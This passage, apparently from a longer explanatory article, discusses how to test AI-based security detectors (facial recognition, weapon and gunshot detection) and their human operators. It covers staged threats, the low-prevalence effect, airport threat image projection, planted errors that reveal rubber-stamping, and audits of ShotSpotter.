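A similar case followed in August at a Sainsbury's in Dulwich. Security staff told Matt Arnold, who was waiting at a self-service checkout, that the shop couldn't serve him because of an alleged incident earlier that week. They told him to contact Facewatch, and Sainsbury's paused the system at that shop, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury's pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*. Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused*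 (2026) reports that Sainsbury's again said employees had mishandled a valid alert. The company said that the system was 99.98% accurate and that a trained manager must review every potential match.

That accuracy figure doesn't measure whether staff approach the right customer after a match. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in 10,000 matches are wrong and that staff approach the wrong customer after 1 in 200 correct matches. Staff mix-ups would then cause about 25 times as many false accusations as the software. Neither the manager's review nor the EU's rule that two people must confirm a face match would prevent these mix-ups, because the reviewers could all be right about the picture while a colleague approaches somebody else.

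Shop employees need to make another check before speaking to the customer. The alert could include a recent full-length picture showing the person's clothes, along with the time and the camera's location, so the employee can compare it with the customer. A colleague watching the live camera could confirm over the radio that the employee had reached the right person. Staff should also be able to repeat the comparison if the customer objects. When Rajah asked questions, he was reportedly directed to a sign about face recognition. Checking the picture behind the alert might have been enough to let him finish his shopping.

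## Testing the operators and the whole system

The Kenwood review found weaknesses that a drill with a cancelled alert could have exposed without involving armed police. An owner can test a security system at four points, and each test can find problems that earlier ones miss.

| When | What to do | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before buying | Run the detector at the site's own entrances without acting on its alarms | Water bottles set it off |
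| On acceptance | Stage threats at a random sample of cameras and doors, and follow each one through to the response | One camera hangs too far from the entrance |
| In routine use | Plant threats and wrong alarms among the real ones; run drills | An operator approves everything after midnight |
| After an incident | Reconstruct each step from the records, then add the case to later tests | A cancellation reached a phone but nobody read it |

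### A trial before purchase

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested Wi-AI, a system meant to detect concealed weapons with Wi-Fi signals. Sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry change the radio waves, and software alerts staff to patterns it associates with a weapon. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system often mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons, and that the school has switched it off. The school could have made Wi-AI its main security system if it had reached 95% accuracy, but the superintendent said it was not near that. CurvePoint, the company behind it, said Hempfield was a test site rather than an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges".

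This went well as a purchasing decision. The school still had its walk-through detectors, and the district will get its money back because the new system never went into full-time use. According to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026), the district was already extending the walk-through detectors to its five elementary schools with $121,000 from a federal grant.

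The 95% accuracy target was less useful than it sounds, because accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are correct, and nearly everyone who enters a school is unarmed. Suppose 2,000 pupils come in each morning and one of them brings a gun once a year. A detector that never raised an alarm would miss the gun but still be more than 99.99% accurate. A detector that correctly cleared 95% of unarmed pupils would raise about 100 false alarms every morning. A contract should therefore set separate limits for missed weapons and false alarms, and name the everyday objects the trial has to include.

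### How many staged threats are enough?

A trial with ordinary pupils measures false alarms but provides little data on missed weapons, because hardly anybody brings one. For the acceptance test, somebody has to carry a replica weapon past the cameras, with the building empty and the police informed.

If a system misses a share m of threats, the chance that it detects n staged threats in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

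highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The same rule gave the highest plausible false alarm rate after a short trial. Matthews reports that Baltimore County connected its gun detector to more than 7,000 cameras in 165 schools, and the table applies the exact formula to a system of that size. It assumes that n randomly chosen cameras are tested once each, and that each camera either can or cannot show the gun clearly enough.

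| Staged trials without a miss | Miss rate could still be | Cameras that might fail, out of 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1,800 |
| 30 | 10% | 670 |
| 60 | 5% | 340 |
| 300 | 1% | 70 |

A buyer who wants 95% confidence in a hit rate of at least 95% needs 59 trials without a miss, or 93 with one miss. The trials also have to differ in the ways real threats would. If the same guard walks past the same camera thirty times at noon, the buyer learns almost nothing about detection at the back entrance at dusk.

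Camera position seems to have mattered in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a 17-year-old killed another student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then himself. The school's Omnilert gun detector did not identify the handgun before the shooting. The district said at the time that the gun had not been close enough to the cameras, and that the system did react to the weapons of officers who came later. A student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system in May 2026. According to Matthews, the complaint alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose limits related to camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility. No court has ruled on those allegations.

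Walking the likely routes with a replica handgun would have shown where the cameras could not pick one out, but it would not have solved the problem of a gun that stays hidden until the attacker fires it.

### Why operators miss rare threats

Operators are more likely to overlook a threat when threats are rare, even if the camera shows it clearly. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on it, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

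The usual explanation is that people change their threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other things (d′) did not reliably change. The effect did not differ significantly between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

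A higher threshold also reduces false alarms. Suppose somebody misses 7% of targets and wrongly reports 3% of harmless images. If their threshold rises until they miss 30% of targets, and nothing else changes, they will wrongly report about 0.2% of harmless images. A manager who sees only the falling number of false alarms could mistake this for an improvement.

When targets are rare, people also look at fewer objects in each image and answer "absent" sooner, according to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

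Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose a different cause. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and asked after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. This was one online experiment that relied on people's reports of their own thoughts, so it doesn't replace the threshold explanation. But the cause matters for a control room, because breaks and varied work might help people whose minds wander, whereas planting extra targets mainly changes how often people expect to see one.

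The effect is not universal. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, people did not miss rare lesions more often than common ones, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Operators should therefore have the least trouble with a man carrying a rifle down an empty corridor, and more with a pistol half hidden by a coat. Real threats are also much rarer among the school district's gun alerts than among the landlord's door alarms, so whoever reviews the gun alerts is more at risk of missing one.

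### Threat image projection

Airports add artificial threats so that screeners see threats more often. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message saying that the image was projected, or that they missed it if they didn't report it in time. Many countries require the system. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

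Some laboratory evidence suggests that planted targets help people find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 32 students search for a T or an O among similar letters. When they mixed 50 planted targets, each followed by feedback, into 150 ordinary searches, the hit rate in the ordinary searches rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. In another experiment, participants got no better at finding a type of target that was never planted. If that applies to security, planting only guns would not help operators find knives.

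Other attempts have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people read each image.

Airports also plant far fewer targets than Becker and colleagues did. A quarter of the students' searches contained a planted target, while *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports a rate of about one in 50 cabin bags. That 2% rate is still within the range that most of the low-prevalence experiments covered, so threat image projection probably reduces the problem without removing it.

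It has an advantage over the feedback in many experiments because cabin baggage screeners get no message after correctly passing a harmless bag. Caruso and colleagues found that people's threshold shifts more when they get feedback after every search, probably because most of the messages confirm that there was nothing to find.

### Do the planted weapons look real?

If screeners can recognise a projected image by its flaws, the system measures how well they spot flaws rather than threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle to neatly packed items. Others showed a placement no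 attacker would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

Screeners rated 65% of the images unrealistic when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when the threat was inside a bag. The researchers recommend placing threats in bags more often, while keeping some in trays so that screeners continue searching trays.

Screeners at that airport found 88% of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this overestimates how many real ones they would find, since a badly placed projected weapon is usually easier to see. Covert tests have given much worse results. In tests that became public in 2015, undercover US government teams got mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The covert tests also covered body scanners and pat-downs, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they are far enough apart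 that no airport or control room should rely on projected threats alone to test its operators.

### How much data makes an individual score fair?

An operator's job may depend on their hit rate, so the rate has to reflect ability rather than luck. Hofer and Schwaninger checked this by comparing each screener's hit rates on even and odd days. If the rate reflects ability, the correlation between the two should be near 1.

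| | Cabin baggage | Hold baggage |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 333 | 74 |
| Images with a projected test | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 |
| Correlation after one month | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Correlation after longer | 0.33 after seven months | Above 0.9 after six months |

For cabin baggage, even seven months of data did not make the scores reliable enough to judge individuals. Comparing successive months instead gave a correlation of at most 0.58. Nearly all the cabin screeners found nearly all the threats, so their scores differed little. The software also inserted each threat into whichever bag came next, which made some screeners' tests harder than others'.

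The hold baggage system used complete prepared images, which is possible when screeners never see the actual bags. Experts chose the bombs and rated the difficulty of the bags. Half of the test images contained no bomb, so the system could also record false alarms.

A hit rate alone can mislead, because a screener who raised an alarm at every bag would score 100%. Among the cabin screeners, the share of ordinary bags that triggered an alarm ranged from 0% to 19%. Two screeners with the same hit rate could therefore differ greatly in how well they distinguish a bomb from a laptop, and d′ would show that difference.

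A control room would have much less data. Suppose an operator gets one planted threat per shift, or 20 a month, and would find 88% of them in the long run. Chance alone would put their monthly score anywhere between 75% and 100%. A year's 240 tests would narrow this range to about 84–92%. Ten such operators together provide 200 tests a month, enough to show that the whole room has become markedly worse, but not to identify who is responsible.

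### An equivalent for a video control room

A control room could test its operators by planting recorded clips among their alarms. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of this for security cameras, so anyone designing such a test has to draw on experience from airports and nuclear sites.

Test videos are harder to make realistic than test X-rays, because operators know the place and the weather. On a rainy night, they would recognise a clip of a dry car park as a test. A remote monitoring centre with hundreds of unfamiliar buildings could use prepared clips, as hold baggage screening uses prepared images. In the office building, having a colleague force the side door would be more convincing.

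The test clips should cover three situations: an alarm correctly marks a burglar, the software wrongly labels a cleaner "intruder", and somebody climbs through a window without setting off an alarm. The second tests whether the operator accepts the wrong label. The clips should also include knives, crowbars and people slipping in behind an employee, as well as guns, because the students in Becker and colleagues' experiment did not get better at spotting kinds of target they had never seen planted.

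The software must block the real response to a recorded test clip. When the operator presses "call police", the software should place no call and tell the operator that this was a test. It should also hold back test clips while a real alarm is waiting. Operators should know that tests happen, but not when.

DOE warns that operators who constantly react to test alarms become complacent, so too many tests would do harm. Recognisable tests would be especially harmful, because operators would come to treat them as another kind of false alarm.

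Covert tests can check what clips cannot, such as whether the guard gets the message and goes to the right door. DOE wants somebody other than the trainers to test operators, with a clear pass or fail and no coaching during the test. It gives its highest rating for testing to sites where several groups run tests, including one from outside. It also recommends measuring the load during a full mock attack. At the best sites, operators acknowledge alarms as quickly during the attack as on an ordinary day, while at poor ones they take at least two minutes longer and never get to some alarms.

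Planted clips can also help schedule breaks. Airport experience suggests that breaks matter most when the load is high, but a control room team may also perform worse at particular hours. If the team finds 90% of the clips before midnight and 70% after three in the morning, the owner has a good reason to shorten the later shifts.

Because skills fade when software does most of the work, operators also need practice without it. An operator could spend an hour a month assessing old alarms with the labels and scores removed, then compare the answers with what happened. Using old alarms avoids switching off a live detector, which would be risky. In the same session, the operator could rehearse a night when the software fails and they have to find the right cameras alone.

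### What does a 98% approval rate mean?

Suppose an operator approves 98 of every 100 police calls that the software proposes. The software may nearly always be right, with the operator catching its few mistakes, or the operator may be approving whatever appears. Testers can distinguish these cases by planting errors, for example by giving each operator 20 deliberately wrong proposals.

| | Good detector, attentive operator | Good detector, inattentive operator | Poor detector, inattentive operator |
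|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed calls that are right | 98 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Calls approved | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Planted errors rejected | 18 of 20 | 0 or 1 of 20 | 0 or 1 of 20 |

The poor detector would eventually cause complaints. The situation in the middle column is more dangerous, because nearly every outcome is correct and the ordinary records don't show that the operator has stopped checking. If a software update then made the detector worse, nobody would catch its mistakes.

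Even a few planted errors can identify extreme cases. An operator who rejects 90% of wrong proposals has about a 92% chance of rejecting at least four of five planted errors, while one who approves nearly everything will almost never do so. Telling a good operator from a mediocre one takes dozens of planted errors. The errors should also be plausible, because an operator who rejects a proposed response to an empty corridor may still approve a response to a cleaner with a mop.

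An operator who rejects nearly every alert poses the same problem in reverse. At a school, planted guns would show whether that operator still looks for the real alerts.

### What to log

DOE's standard rates 13 features of an alarm system and its operators from 1 to 5, then averages them into one score for the system and another for the operators. In its example, the operators get 4.5 for acknowledging alarms quickly but 2 for performance tests, which corresponds to test scores of 65–75%. Their overall score, an unremarkable 3.1, doesn't show this gap. Operators who acknowledge alarms quickly but often fail tests may just be pressing the button early, so an owner should consider the measures separately.

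| Measure | Where to get it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Staged threats; thefts and weapons that people discover in other ways; samples of footage without alarms | Real incidents are too few to give a rate |
| False alarms, by cause | The operator's record of each alarm | Somebody may count unexplained alarms as correct |
| Time from alarm to decision | Time stamps, including the slowest 5% | An acknowledgement is not a decision |
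| Responses the operator refused | Refusals compared with what the guard or police found | A refused alarm often gets no further check |
| Responses the operator started against the software's advice | The same comparison | Few of them may mean a good detector or a passive operator |
| Responses that continued after a cancellation | Cancellation times matched with guard and police records | The security system's own log may stop at the cancellation |
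| Harm to people | Reports of injuries, searches, handcuffing and people shut in or out | Many people never complain |

The last two measures require records from the police, schools or tenants, so the owner should agree on access before an incident. Without those records, a false alarm that the operator cancelled in two minutes would count as a success even if officers later handcuffed somebody because of it.

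After an incident, reviewers should start with the frames and messages as people saw them at the time, and look for the first step where a different action would have changed the outcome. They should then add the case to the test set. Maryland's inspector general found that a combination of hand movements, the object's position and its reflections had set off the Kenwood alert, so a tester could recreate that combination after every software update. Reviewers should treat near misses the same way, because they are more common and provide test cases without anyone getting hurt.

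### What counts do and do not measure

Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that an AI detection system in one school district identified six real firearms. This is a real benefit, since any of those detections could have prevented a death. But the count alone doesn't establish the system's hit rate, which would be 100% if it missed no guns and 50% if it missed six. The benefit also depends on how many false alarms the system raised and whether staff would have found the guns anyway.

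Cities have examined gunshot detection more thoroughly. ShotSpotter, the best-known system, uses outdoor microphones to locate sounds that resemble gunfire, and the company's reviewers listen to them before alerting the police. In 2021, Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from a 17-month period. Police recorded evidence of a gun-related crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. A 2024 audit by New York City's comptroller found that police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings in the months it sampled. In June 2023, they confirmed 122 of 940 alerts and spent about 427 hours on the rest, or roughly half an hour each.

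The company has advertised an accuracy of 97%. The figures differ so much mainly because they treat alerts after which officers find nothing differently. The company counts an alert as wrong only if the police report an error, while the audits count only confirmed alerts as successes. When officers find nothing, somebody may have fired a gun and taken the cartridge cases away, or a firework may have gone off. The actual positive predictive value is probably somewhere between 9% and 97%, and the records aren't enough to narrow that range much. Auditors could measure misses by staging gunfire at known times and places, but this wouldn't measure how often fireworks cause alerts. To measure that, they would need independent evidence, such as video, for a random sample of alerts.

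Researchers later studied whether the alerts made people safer. In Kansas City, Eric Piza and colleagues found that police recovered more ballistic evidence and more guns in the area with detectors, but found no reduction in shootings. In Chicago, which stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024, Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares studied what happened to other emergency calls as police districts adopted the system. Dispatchers took about a minute longer to send officers to urgent 911 calls, and the officers arrived almost two minutes later. This was probably because officers were busy answering gunshot alerts. Nobody could have found these delays in the alert records, because they affected people who had called for help with something else.
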